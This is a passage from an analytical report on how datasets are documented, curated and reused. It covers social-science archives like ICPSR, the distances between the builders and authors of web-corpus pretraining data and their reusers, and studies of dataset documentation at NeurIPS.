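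Pasquetto, Borgman and Wofford call this the *data creators' advantage*. Those who made a dataset know things about it that others need, and they can trade that knowledge for a place in the next project. *Why it takes a village to manage and share data* (2021) notes that some researchers withhold their data to keep this bargaining power, while others release data to attract collaborators. Creators may also fear having to tutor everyone who downloads the file.

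These findings should not be generalized to all of science. Both studies drew on evidence from CENS, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent studies would be. Wallis and colleagues also expect small field projects to differ from astronomy or genomics, where large teams collect data for a whole community. Social scientists are another exception because they regularly base new research on surveys that others conducted. ICPSR identified 8,461 publications from 2006 to 2012 that cited its data. New analysis of other people's data is therefore possible on a large scale, at least for structured surveys with professional curators and decades of experience behind them.

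### What creators know but do not write down

Much of the creators' advantage is *tacit knowledge*, which people use without putting it into words and may be unable to explain fully. People leave some of it unrecorded because it is too familiar to mention. A good questionnaire can draw out that part, but the rest is harder to capture.

One difficulty is that knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts about it. In the food survey, an experienced interviewer may be able to tell when someone is guessing at last week's spending. The interviewer could list a few of the signs, such as round numbers and quick answers, but someone who read the list would not acquire the skill. They also wouldn't know which of the 1,960 answers the interviewer had doubted.

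Another difficulty is that there is no natural limit to the facts one could record about how a dataset was collected, and their importance depends on the question. A CENS scientist who had placed sensors in a river told Wallis and colleagues that sharing the data would mean explaining the technology, then the bend in the river, the plants nearby and the fact that "there was a log over here". The log could matter a great deal to someone studying water speed, but not at all to someone studying air temperature. Creators can't document everything, and they often don't know what a future user will ask. Matthew Mayernik, who also studied CENS, found that its researchers could not readily imagine what others would do with their data, so they gave documentation a low priority.

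A conversation avoids much of this difficulty because the participants can ask each other questions that the writer of a document would have to anticipate. The archaeologist who went to Tulsa knew which descriptions were confusing, and the excavator knew the site, so they could go straight to what mattered.

Newcomers often want to know why data producers made their decisions. Faniel, Kriesberg and Yakel, in *Data Reuse and Sensemaking among Novice Social Scientists*, examined how 22 novices made sense of data. The novices were particularly interested in how producers had turned qualitative material into numbers and measured concepts without an established definition, and in how to match datasets. They looked for the producer's rationale in each case. A reader may learn from a codebook that 3 means "not too happy" without learning why the team offered three answers instead of five. Novices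 in the DIPIR interviews also asked their professors which data to use, and one was willing to accept the advice without understanding the reasons.

Curators at an archive can ask some of these questions for the reuser. Thomer and colleagues interviewed 37 staff at ICPSR, including ten curators and seven of their supervisors. Several said they imagined being the dataset's first user and asked what they would need to know. They compared the data with the documentation, looked for gaps and took problems to the project's investigators.

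This work involves tacit knowledge too. One curator found the official processing plan useful but also scrolled through the frequency of every answer, and had often found problems that way that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Some curators described the metadata before touching the data, while others left it until last. One objected that some of the archive's standards were just somebody's preferences. Thomer and colleagues studied a single mature archive, so practice elsewhere may differ. They also relied on interviews and work records and did not watch the curators directly.

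Curators also have to question the investigators while somebody still remembers the answers. Borgman and Groth list time as one of six kinds of distance between the people who create data and those who reuse it.

### Whether better documentation leads to more reuse

Documentation may be able to replace only part of what creators know, and the DIPIR team's survey provides some numbers on how much difference it makes. *Social Scientists' Satisfaction with Data Reuse*, by Faniel, Kriesberg and Yakel, describes "a survey of 1,480 journal article authors" who had cited ICPSR data. That is the number of people the team invited, though later writers sometimes give it as the number surveyed. The team received 249 usable replies, a response rate of 16.8%, then dropped nine people whose journals had no ranking and three outliers, leaving 237 in the analysis.

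Each respondent recalled one of their own articles and rated the data on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey asked about qualities such as completeness, credibility and ease of access, about the documentation, and about the respondent's satisfaction with the experience. People who rated the documentation more highly also tended to be more satisfied, as did people who gave higher ratings to several other qualities, including completeness and ease of access.

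The survey is weaker evidence than it may appear. It invited only people who had already published an article with the data, so it missed anyone who gave up because the documentation was too poor to use. Five in six of those invited did not give a usable reply. Respondents rated both the documentation and their own satisfaction, and those whose projects went well may have rated both more favorably for that reason.

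Download records do not depend on people's memory. Hemphill, Pienta and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Properties of Data, Their Curation, and Their Funding Relate to Reuse?*, used ICPSR's records and found that people downloaded datasets more often when curators had done more work on them. Datasets that institutions had deposited, and those with outside funding for archiving, also had more downloads. A download is not necessarily a reuse, since many people only look at the file.

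In *Dataset Reuse* (2020), Laura Koesten and colleagues looked well beyond social science, examining more than 1.4 million data files in over 65,000 repositories on GitHub, a site where people publish code and data. They used engagement measures, such as how many users had copied a repository, as a substitute for reuse, and related these to features of the data and its description. Repositories with fuller documentation in the README file, which introduces a repository to visitors, tended to have more engagement. But people may copy a repository for its code and never open the data.

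All three studies agree, but they are correlational, and there are good reasons to doubt that documentation explains the whole association. A well-funded team can afford both better data and better documentation, and its work may attract users whatever the README contains. Popularity can also lead to better documentation, for example when users of a GitHub repository report what confuses them and the owner adds an explanation.

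At ICPSR, according to Thomer and colleagues, supervisors consider a study's potential impact when deciding which datasets to process first, and funders influence how much curation each one gets. If staff give more curation to datasets they expect to be popular, curation and downloads will be correlated even if curation attracts no users. An archive could learn more by randomly choosing which of several similar datasets get fuller curation and then comparing their use, but none of these studies did that.

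Documentation almost certainly has some effect, since a codebook can keep someone from averaging in the codes for missing answers. But it is unclear how many more people would use a dataset if its documentation were better, and an archive would need to know that to decide how much to spend on documentation.

### What curation costs, and who pays

The Dutch study of heritage institutions found that most of the cost of archiving is labor. At ICPSR, curators logged how they spent about 48,000 hours between February 2017 and December 2019. Thomer and colleagues trained a program to sort the log entries by type of work. It was right about three quarters of the time, so the hours for each type are approximate.

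| Work | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quality checks | 13,075 | 27% |
| Transforming data | 12,363 | 26% |
| Tasks other than curation | 6,641 | 14% |
| Initial review and planning | 5,778 | 12% |
| Communication | 3,249 | 7% |
| Documentation | 3,094 | 6% |
| Metadata | 2,669 | 6% |
| Other | 1,157 | 2% |

Writing documentation and metadata took only about an eighth of the time. Curators spent far more time checking and organizing the files, which included marking missing values and adding the wording of survey questions. Some of this work is effectively documentation. The rest fixes faults that users would otherwise have to read about. An estimate of the time documentation takes will therefore be much too low if it counts only the hours spent writing.

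The total is probably too low as well. It equals about nine full-time workers, but the archive had 32 curators when Thomer and colleagues described it, so the logs may leave out much of the work. The archive also puts more effort into some datasets than others. Every dataset gets basic curation, which includes a codebook, a permanent identifier and a check for anything that could reveal who the respondents were. Only some get the most intensive curation, which adds custom documentation and lets users search the data by variable.

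If nobody does this work at the archive, reusers have to do it themselves. Pasquetto and colleagues quote estimates that businesses combining data from several sources spend up to 80% or more of a project's time on cleaning. That figure comes from a popular book and is a poor guide to any particular project. But when a hundred reusers each have to clean the same file, it would usually take less total work for one curator to clean it once.

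The same work is wasted on a file that nobody reuses. Wallis and colleagues note that the creator pays to prepare the data and an archive or university pays to look after them, while the benefits go to reusers who may never exist. They consider this arrangement unworkable if it applies to all data and, like Borgman and Groth, would rather ask which data are worth the investment. Large sky surveys and the human genome clearly were, because the cost was spread over many users. It is much harder to tell whether data on the root growth of a few plants or the wind in one mountain range are worth it. Demand would be a sensible guide, but people can't ask for data they can't find or understand. Someone therefore has to pay for at least some of the work before knowing whether anyone wants the data.

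## Why a web corpus is far from its reusers

Reusers need more help with a dataset when they have less in common with its creator. An economist who runs surveys could probably use the food survey with only a codebook, but a novelist who wanted it for details of ordinary life might need someone to explain it. Borgman and Groth call this gap between creator and reuser *distance* and divide it into six kinds. They argue that as distance grows, reuse takes more work and is less likely to succeed.

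### The six distances

| Distance | It is short when the reuser | An example of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | works in the creator's field | A musician wants to use an infrared astronomer's data |
| Methods | knows how to produce such data | A researcher trained in experiments has to interpret a survey |
| Collaboration | works with the creator | Teams with different software exchange plain spreadsheets and lose information |
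| Curation | gets data that somebody has checked and described | A link downloads a spreadsheet with no explanation |
| Purpose | wants the data for the creator's original purpose | A teacher uses a researcher's figures on energy use |
| Time | uses the data soon, with precise records of dates | Astronomers in California observe "tonight" in Hawaii, and the telescope's clock stamps the data with tomorrow's date |

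The framework is meant to help creators decide where to focus their effort. For the dataset on energy use in one region, no single document would suit climate modelers, teachers and policymakers. The modelers would benefit most from precise records of time and from software that loads the data into their models. Teachers would need educational material, and policymakers would want files that open in familiar tools.

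Borgman and Groth built the framework from published research on data sharing, much of it interviews and fieldwork, including Borgman's own work at CENS. The framework therefore organizes evidence such as scientists' accounts of reuse, but does not test it independently. They acknowledge this, calling their claims "testable hypotheses" and only comparing distances along a continuum, with no unit of measurement. They also write that good documentation "resulted in" higher satisfaction in the ICPSR survey, but the survey found only a correlation.

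Each distance probably adds work, but nobody has shown how much it adds when the other five stay the same. Reusers from a different field usually also have different methods and purposes, so the effects are hard to separate. For example, archives for long-running space telescopes such as Hubble now lead to more journal articles than new observations do, which fits the idea that good curation shortens distance. But most people who use those archives are astronomers, who already share a field and its methods. A better test would give the same dataset to groups of reusers who differ in only one respect and record how many hours each group needs.

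### Two creators at different distances

Borgman and Groth write about researchers who reuse research data. They exclude data mining, and they mention Common Crawl mainly as an example of the cost of sharing data. Applying the six distances to web corpora is therefore this report's extension of their argument, and it may not hold.

Applying this to a web corpus requires one adjustment, because the corpus has both a builder who assembled it and page authors who wrote its text. A reuser, such as a laboratory that trains a model on a corpus it downloaded, may be close to one and very far from the other.

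The laboratory that reuses a web corpus and the team that built it share a field, machine learning, but the people who wrote its pages may be dentists, knitters or tenants, and no team has expertise in everything they wrote about. The corpus contains every page that passed certain filters, and the pages are not sorted by subject. *Organize the Web* (2025) contrasts web corpora with ImageNet, an image collection whose creators worked from an explicit hierarchy of concepts.

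*Methods.* If the builder has released its code, the laboratory can read it to see how the filters work, but it has no comparable way to learn whether whoever wrote a scraped recipe ever cooked the dish.

*Collaboration.* Builders often know one another and can answer each other's questions, but most page authors have no contact with them, and some publishers are in open dispute with the crawler's operator.

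Rules and classifiers curate the documents in a web corpus, and people look at very few of them. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) observes that most pretraining datasets come with little or no metadata about context or provenance.

*Purpose.* The laboratory and the corpus builder both want text that makes a good model, but the people who wrote the web pages wanted to do things like sell a car or settle an argument. The builder's specific purpose can also differ from the laboratory's. Desai and colleagues describe how academic researchers created BookCorpus to train a model that judged how similar sentences were. Google later used it to pretrain the language model BERT, and others followed. Critics then objected to some of its contents and to likely breaches of copyright. Its creators no longer distribute it, but copies are still available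 elsewhere.

Time separates a web corpus from its reusers. A laboratory may train in 2026 on a page that someone wrote in 2009 and a crawler captured in 2016, without knowing when the page was written. The laboratory's distance from the corpus's builders is short at first and grows as those builders change jobs.

The laboratory is therefore close to the builder and about as far from the authors as possible. The company that uses the resulting model to draft doctors' notes is far from both.

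Common Crawl is one of the most heavily reused datasets in the world, even though Borgman and Groth's account suggests that this much distance should make successful reuse unlikely. This is probably because a developer can get a working model without understanding the data. An economist who ignores the codebook soon gets an absurd average, whereas a training program accepts any text. Distance therefore does little to prevent reuse of web corpora, but it does prevent people from judging whether the data suit their purpose. They may not notice this until somebody asks a question about the data that no one can answer.

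### What the builder knows and what it never knew

The builder knows some of the missing context and could write it down. This *recoverable context* includes each filter's settings, the reasons for them, and the options the team tried and rejected. A reader of the Olmo team's code could find its threshold for English, but would have to ask the team what else it had considered. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, makes a related distinction between answers that can be worked out from released data and code and those the developer gives explicitly for a particular release.

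Filter settings are worth recording even when they look like minor technical details. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* reports that a neural network can identify which of several web corpora a passage came from far more accurately than a person can, even though the builders used similar steps to build the corpora. The differences between the corpora also appear in text generated by models trained on them.

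Much of the context that can be recovered would take only a sentence to record. OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) points out that OpenAI did not state the days or times when it collected the links, though somebody at the company presumably knew them.

The reasons may be weak. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) write in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that builders often rely on intuitions that lack empirical support. A team might therefore have to record that it copied a threshold from an earlier corpus and never tried another. That record would still help a reuser, who might otherwise assume that the team had chosen the value carefully.

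Other context never reached the builder, including why someone wrote a page, who they were, and whom they were writing for. A satisfied customer, the manufacturer's marketing department or a computer program could have written the same glowing mattress review, word for word. The builder cannot recover this context, however carefully it documents the corpus. Some of it exists elsewhere, since a forum's owner may know a member's age and the member certainly does, but nobody can interview the people who wrote 9.7 billion documents.

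The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. The original HTML sometimes includes a name and a date, which a builder can keep or throw away. A classifier can also guess whether a review is an advertisement. This may be useful, but a reuser needs to know that the label is a guess and how often the classifier is wrong.

The distinction helps settle how much documentation a dataset's creators are responsible for, which Bhardwaj and colleagues found hard to decide when they applied curation principles to machine-learning datasets. It seems reasonable to hold creators responsible for documenting what they knew and decided, and to ask them to mark the rest as unknown. Survey codebooks already mark missing information this way. The General Social Survey, for example, has a code for "no answer", so readers don't have to wonder whether the interviewer forgot to record something.

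### Are older people represented?

A reuser might ask whether a dataset represents people over 75. For the food survey, this can be answered fairly well. The team's *sampling frame*, the list from which it drew its sample, was the register of private homes. Suppose it drew 3,200 addresses and got its 2,000 interviews from them, a response rate of 62.5%. Suppose also that people over 75 head 15% of the region's private households according to a census, but only 220 (11%) of the 2,000 households interviewed.

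The reuser now knows that older households are underrepresented and by how much. A standard correction is to give each of them a weight equal to the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

$$\frac{0.15}{0.11} \approx 1.36$$

Each older household then counts as 1.36 households. This weighting works if the older people who answered resemble those who did not, which may be false if those in poor health tended to refuse. It also can't account for people in care homes, who were never in the sampling frame. But the reuser knows about both problems and can decide whether they matter for the question being studied.

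A filtered crawl has no list of people from which anyone drew a sample, and nobody declined to take part. The amount of text from a group $g$ depends on a series of quantities:

$$T_g = N_g \times w_g \times c_g \times f_g$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of people in the group and $w_g$ is the average number of pages each has written. The crawler captured a fraction $c_g$ of those pages, and a fraction $f_g$ of the captured pages survived filtering and deduplication. The builder can get $N_g$ from a census but doesn't know $w_g$ or $c_g$. It could measure $f_g$ if it knew which pages the group had written, but it doesn't know that either.

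Differences in writing, crawling and filtering rates can compound. Suppose that people over 75 make up 15% of adults. If they write a third as many pages per person as other adults, the crawler captures their pages at half the usual rate and the filters keep them at 80% of the usual rate, they will have written about 2% of the corpus. If filtering is the only difference, their share will be about 12%. These rates are invented, but a reader could not tell from a typical corpus's documentation which case is closer to the truth.

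Each step in building a web corpus may lose some people's writing. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential critique of ever larger language models, note that younger people and those in rich countries are overrepresented online. Some older adults prefer blogs to the big social media sites for discussing sensitive subjects such as age discrimination, and a crawler that follows links is less likely to find a blog with few incoming links. Filters can then remove more. The well-known corpus C4 dropped every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues argue that this must have suppressed some sites made by and for LGBTQ people. Desai and colleagues add that filters for "high quality" text, which often compare it with sources such as Wikipedia, have been found to select against writing from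 poorer, less educated and rural areas.

These arguments indicate the likely direction of the bias for some groups, but not its size. The available figures can also mislead. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. WebText contains pages that Reddit users linked to, so the survey describes the people who chose the pages. The people who wrote them might have been much older.

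Searching the finished corpus is not a reliable way to find pages written by older people. A search for "my grandchildren" would find some of them, along with novels, advertisements for retirement homes and jokes, but it would miss pages by an 80-year-old who writes only about motorcycles.

### Collecting under a policy

Jo and Gebru think that machine learning should deal with such gaps before collecting anything, as archives do. They mean archives of documents and photographs more than those of scientific data. Archives of documents and photographs once focused on governments and elites, and began to record other people's lives in earnest only after social history grew in the 1960s. Jo and Gebru place collecting on a scale from *laissez-faire*, which takes whatever is available, to *interventionist*, in which people decide what belongs. Web crawling is near the laissez-faire end, and a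 curated archive is near the interventionist end.

At the Hoover Archives in California, for example, collecting starts with a mission statement about subjects, followed by a more specific policy on what the archive collects, what it does not, and where to look. Committees handle these two stages. Professional staff then appraise each possible acquisition for relevance, rarity, authenticity and future value. They later go through the individual folders and may discard private or irrelevant material. Archivists also record the decisions made along the way.

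Jo and Gebru tried the approach on WebText, which held about 8 million documents. They drafted a mission statement saying that the corpus consisted of pages linked from Reddit and was intended for research on language models, not for commercial use. They then drafted a statement for a second dataset that would fill WebText's gaps by covering the everyday English of Americans who rarely write online. Its collectors would search community archives, send staff or recording kits to rural areas and immigrant neighborhoods, and gather oral histories.

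The second proposal would take far more work than the first. A mission statement takes a few days to write and would help the users of any corpus, including one built entirely by crawling, but it can supply only recoverable context. The second dataset would supply the kind of context that a crawl lacks, because the collectors would meet the speakers and could ask who they were. However, if an hour of speech yields about 12,000 tokens, then providing just 1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take nearly five million hours of recordings. A much smaller collection could not replace the crawl, but developers could still use it to test how well a model handles such speech, or repeat it during training.

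Jo and Gebru anticipate much of this. They say no point on their scale is best in every case, and concede that full-time staff and thorough records are expensive for large datasets. They also recognize that selective collecting gives power to whoever selects. They answer that several people working under a written policy are a better safeguard than one engineer deciding alone. This seems right, since the engineer's filters are also selective and fewer people get to argue about them.

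### Collecting no more than one can document

Bender and colleagues are stricter. They recommend that teams budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget can cover thoroughly. Otherwise, they warn, a team incurs *documentation debt*, where its datasets are both undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

What this rule permits depends on what "thoroughly" means. If it means that a person spends one minute on each document, the rule would prohibit web corpora. Ten curators, each working 2,000 hours a year, would review 1.2 million documents a year. They would need just under seven years to finish WebText and about 8,000 years to finish the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's deduplication.

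Developers have a strong reason to resist that outcome. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes general web data as valued for its volume and variety, which help models generalize. Bender and colleagues themselves accept that transformers, the current type of model, had kept improving with more data. The largest training set in their 2021 table was 745 gigabytes. Developers have since used far more, and their models have become far more capable. Better methods and more computing power also contributed, but anyone who proposes a return to small corpora would have to accept much weaker models.

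The rule is more reasonable if it applies to decisions and sources. A filter threshold takes as long to explain for a billion pages as for a thousand, so the work of recording recoverable context depends mainly on how many choices the builder made. The number of sources can also be small enough for a team to describe each one carefully. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Its builders assembled it because earlier collections of this kind were too small or too low in quality to produce strong models. The need for scale therefore makes it reasonable not to document every page by hand, but it doesn't justify omitting the reasons for a filter.

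Another reply is that builders can describe a corpus after collecting it. *Organize the Web*, for example, designs categories for existing web pages so that builders can see what their corpora contain and choose among the parts. This weakens the second half of the definition of documentation debt, because software can now describe corpora that no group of people could read. But the paper also supports Bender and colleagues' complaint, since it calls curation "opaque and uninformed" when builders do not understand what is in their corpora.

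Someone can describe a text's subject, language or amount of repetition later, but they can't reconstruct why a team rejected an option if nobody kept notes, or discover who wrote the mattress review. Builders can therefore safely postpone counting topics, but they should write down the reasons for their decisions while the people who made them are still around.

### Purposes nobody foresaw

Some would object that fitness for purpose is the wrong standard for a general-purpose corpus. Its builder can't know whether someone will use a model trained on it to write poems or check invoices, so the corpus has no single purpose to fit.

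Builders of web corpora do select text for a purpose, which according to Desai and colleagues is mainly to improve a model's performance on later tasks. A builder can report which tasks it used to compare filters, so that someone who plans to use the model for a very different task knows the text wasn't selected for it. Desai and colleagues also worry that the label "general purpose" makes a corpus sound comprehensive, even though its builder has left out a great deal, sometimes by accident.

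Archives have also long served uses nobody predicted. Borgman and Groth mention volunteers who transcribe weather observations from the logs of 19th-century ships, and old diaries that recorded when flowers bloomed and birds arrived. The logs and diaries now help climate researchers. The people who wrote them are dead and never imagined this use, so unforeseen uses and absent creators are not unique to the web.

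The weather observations remain useful because crews normally recorded the date and the ship's position in the log, which they could do without foreseeing climate science. This suggests that when future uses are unknown, the best policy is to preserve plain facts about origin and let later users judge whether the material suits their purpose. Desai and colleagues describe an archival principle for doing this, which is to keep material in its original order and record where it came from. For a web page, the nearest equivalent is to record its address, the date of capture and its connection to the rest of the site.

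Even well-kept collections need further explanation when people use them in a new way. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (Lee, 2022) offers a new set of questions for projects that apply machine learning to library and museum collections, because existing machine learning checklists were not designed for such material. One concern is that how a library digitized its holdings can affect a model's results. Librarians had managed those collections for years, but their earlier readers had less reason to care about the details of digitization.

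The comparison with archives has a limit, because an archive's readers see the documents and can make part of the judgment themselves. A climate scientist can examine one ship's log, notice that the ship's thermometer seems to read too high, and set the log aside. A model trainer takes in billions of pages at once, and whoever builds on the model usually receives none of them. The company drafting doctors' notes has only the model and whatever the people before it wrote down.

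## How well machine-learning datasets are documented, and whether readers use it

An archive can reject a poorly documented dataset, but anyone can put a dataset online without documentation. Since 2018, machine-learning researchers have proposed several standard formats for describing datasets. Creators use these formats by choice or because a conference requires them, and the resulting documentation varies widely.

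### The main formats

A *datasheet* is a list of questions that a dataset's creators answer in prose. Timnit Gebru and colleagues took the idea from the electronics industry, which has standard ways of documenting components. Heger, Marquis and colleagues, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, count 51 questions in the datasheet. Sixteen are about the dataset's contents, eleven are about its collection, and the rest cover its purpose, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question about processing gives removing records as an example, so it would probably remind the food survey's team of the 40 households it deleted. Gebru and colleagues chose not to automate the answers because they wanted creators to think about their choices.

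Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements* for language datasets in 2018. In a data statement, a dataset's creators describe the people whose language they collected and the variety of language those people use. Readers can then judge whether a system that works on this text will work for other speakers. Psychologists describe the participants in an experiment for a similar reason. The builders of a web-scraped corpus could not complete most of a data statement because they never learned who wrote the pages.

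Google researchers introduced *data cards* in 2022. Like product documentation, a data card starts with a short overview for everyone, followed by technical detail and then the human decisions that a reader could not infer from the data. Hugging Face has its own *dataset card*, a web page that combines free text with a few labelled fields such as language and licence.

These four formats are for people to read, whereas *Croissant* is mainly for software. It gives each fact a labelled field, as DDI does for surveys. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes four parts: general information such as the name and licence, a list of files, the structure of the records, and details specific to machine learning, such as which records are for training and which are for testing. An extension for responsible AI adds fields such as known biases and limitations.

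Croissant takes its vocabulary from an older standard, Schema.org, which website owners use to describe their pages to search engines, and some of its provenance fields from another, PROV. For the food survey, the list of fields and their types would provide some of the information in a codebook. The list is much less informative for a web corpus, in which the most important field might just be called "text". A builder could produce a valid file of core metadata without mentioning any filters.

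### Rating datasets by a curator's standards

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how well machine-learning documentation meets the standards of data curation. The first version of their rubric had 19 elements. Each had a minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails, and a standard of excellence, which it meets fully, partly or not at all. For data processing, creators meet the minimum by describing how they cleaned or transformed the data, and reach excellence by also explaining why they made those decisions and what effects they might have. The food survey's team would meet the minimum by reporting the 40 deletions, but would also need to justify them and discuss their possible effects to fully meet the standard of excellence.

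Passing is easy because raters accept any discussion of an element, whatever its quality. They also rate only the documentation, so a careful team that wrote little down would do badly.

In the first study, Bhardwaj and colleagues rated 25 randomly chosen datasets from the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They had four difficulties applying ideas from data curation.

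Engineers and archivists use some of the same words differently. Engineers call a system reliable if it performs consistently, whereas archivists call data reliable if it accurately represents the facts. One rater gave a dataset full marks for reliability because it had a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan, while another gave it none because the documentation did not discuss reliability in connection with reuse.

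Raters also interpreted the criteria differently. When one dataset's documentation included the usual statement about possible negative impacts, one rater gave it partial credit. A second wanted more than a standard statement, and a third saw no identifiable risk in the dataset and so no need for more.

Some ratings required technical expertise that a rater may not have. Raters disagreed about whether a dataset in CSV, a common spreadsheet format, would work easily with other software. Almost any program can open a CSV file, but nobody can use it properly unless its creators have defined every column. Checking this for more complicated formats takes specialist knowledge.

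The last difficulty was deciding what creators are responsible for documenting. When one team wrote that curating data for language models is specialized work, one rater accepted this as a statement of the expertise behind the dataset, while the other two considered it a remark about the field. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest following the chain of custody, with creators documenting everything they did themselves and pointing to other people's documentation for the rest. A corpus builder could do this by explaining its filters and linking to Common Crawl's records, but the people who wrote the web pages left no documentation to link to.

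Raters disagreed on 32% of ratings in a training round, then on 25%, 23% and finally 7% in later rounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from clearer criteria and how much from practice. Another explanation for the last and largest drop is that raters began reading one another's ratings and revising their own in that round.

### What the second study found

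For *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues revised the rubric, reduced it to 18 elements and brought the total to 60 datasets. The main results come from a final round of 30, ten each from 2021, 2022 and 2023. Two raters scored every dataset, taking about an hour each.

| Group | Elements | Minimum standard in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Purpose; how the team turned a real problem into a dataset | All passed on purpose |
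| Ethics and reflection | Ethics; domain knowledge; context awareness; environmental footprint | None passed on context awareness or footprint |
| Data pipeline | Collection; processing; annotation | 93% passed on each |
| Data quality | Suitability; representativeness; authenticity; reliability; structured documentation | All passed on suitability and reliability |
| Data management | The four FAIR principles | Findability and reusability needed particular improvement |

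The best dataset met 86% of the minimum criteria and the worst met 39%. At the standard of excellence, the best received full marks on half the elements and the two worst on none. Creators did best on subjects that any machine-learning paper has to cover, such as why the dataset is needed and how they collected it.

The perfect score for reliability should be read with caution, because papers tended to pass by describing what the data represented, such as the videos a team had taken screen captures from. They tended to miss the higher standard because they gave readers no way to check that description, such as access to the videos. A food survey with fifty invented households could pass in the same way.

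The median agreement between raters in the final round was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This figure is for the average of the two raters' scores. The equivalent for a single rater is about 0.82, which is still high. But the raters had trained together and discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, so two strangers using the same rubric would probably agree less.

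The median dataset passed 78% of the minimum criteria in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, even though NeurIPS tightened its requirements over those years. The share with structured documentation, such as a datasheet, fell from 80% to 50%, but with ten datasets a year, that is a drop from eight to five, which could easily be chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of improvement.

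Few of the study's 60 datasets resemble a pretraining corpus, although they include RefinedWeb, which was built from Common Crawl. The study is therefore better evidence about the habits of machine-learning researchers than about web corpora.

### Whether a positionality statement is a fair test

No dataset passed on context awareness, mainly because of how the raters tested for it. The rubric in the first study accepted either a *positionality statement*, which is a short account of who the researchers are and how their backgrounds may have influenced their work, or a "similar reflection" on social, political and historical context. In the second study, Bhardwaj and colleagues report that papers failed because they lacked a dedicated positionality statement, and that a list of the authors' institutions did not count.

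There is good reason to ask about a dataset's creators. People with different backgrounds may disagree about whether a comment is offensive, so it matters who wrote the labelling instructions. For a web corpus, it would help readers to know whether anyone on the team could read the languages being filtered.

But a team could pass by describing its members' nationalities and training, without mentioning any decision these affected. A team that explained in detail who speaks in its recordings, where and why, but said nothing about itself, would fail, even though it had told anyone reusing the data far more about it. Some researchers may also have good reasons not to publish personal details such as their religion or a disability.

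*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) covered the same track and years but got a very different result because it defined context differently. It examined 232 NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023 that presented datasets. Among those with language data, 72% documented the speech context, roughly the circumstances in which people spoke or wrote. So some NeurIPS papers do explain the context of their data, despite the 0%. The 0% reflects a narrower fault, which is that the papers rarely discuss the people who made the dataset.

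A fairer test would be whether the creators state which choices depended on their own knowledge or values, and what they chose. A positionality statement could do this, but so could a paragraph explaining that nobody on the team read Polish, so a Polish colleague checked a sample.

To pass the test for environmental footprint, creators had to measure the footprint of making their dataset, and none did. The omission matters for tracking how much energy machine learning uses, but it has little bearing on whether a dataset suits a particular purpose.

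These two elements lower every score, but the differences between datasets and the trend remain without them. If they were excluded, the best dataset would have passed 97% of the minimum criteria and the worst 44%. The yearly medians would have been 88%, 75% and 69%.

### Scientific data judged by machine learning's needs

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data* mainly examined data papers in scientific journals, which are articles that describe a dataset so that others can use it. It checked them for information that machine-learning developers want, almost the reverse of what Bhardwaj and colleagues did. The journals did much worse than NeurIPS.

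| Subject covered | Journal data papers | NeurIPS dataset papers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalizing from the data | 8% | 65% |
| Social concerns | 12% | 58% |
| Speech context (language data only) | 17% | 72% |

Part of this gap is harmless, because a geologist who publishes soil measurements has little reason to discuss stereotypes. But if all the samples came from one valley, the geologist has reason to say so. The 8% for limits on generalizing is therefore a real weakness that would affect other geologists as well as machine-learning developers.

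Together, the two tests suggest that researchers document what people in their own field expect. The NeurIPS checklist requires authors to say whether they discuss their work's limitations and societal effects, and NeurIPS papers often discuss both. NeurIPS did not ask about positionality statements, and raters found none. If these expectations explain the difference, a conference or archive can improve documentation by asking for specific facts, but probably only on the subjects it asks about.

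### What happened when NeurIPS required metadata

NeurIPS gradually required more of authors. When its Datasets and Benchmarks track began in 2021, it required a public link and a licence, but only encouraged formats such as datasheets and data statements. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that even the later policies mostly concern descriptive metadata, and proposes measuring the quality of the data as well.

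In 2025 NeurIPS made a Croissant file compulsory. Its review of the year found that 11.9% of accepted papers had no licence in their metadata when first submitted, 4.9% had no description and 3.5% had no link. Al Attrach and colleagues could later retrieve a Croissant file for 426 of 497 accepted papers, or 86%. Very few authors used the responsible-AI extension, which remained optional.

Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle automatically generate the core of a Croissant file when someone uploads a dataset, but leave the responsible-AI fields for authors to fill in. Requiring Croissant files therefore produced a lot of metadata about files and formats, but little about how people had made the data or what was wrong with them.

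The automatic part did help reviewers. Of the 155 who answered a survey, 69% found the new metadata reports useful, and 77% said the datasets were easy to access. But 11% had judged the datasets from the papers without looking at the data. The share among all 2,680 reviewers in the track may be higher, since those who skipped the data were perhaps less likely to answer a survey about it.

For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets. It also made responsible-AI metadata compulsory, as announced by Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. According to the hosting guidelines from NeurIPS, authors must now cover:

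- the data's limitations, and uses the authors advise against
- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
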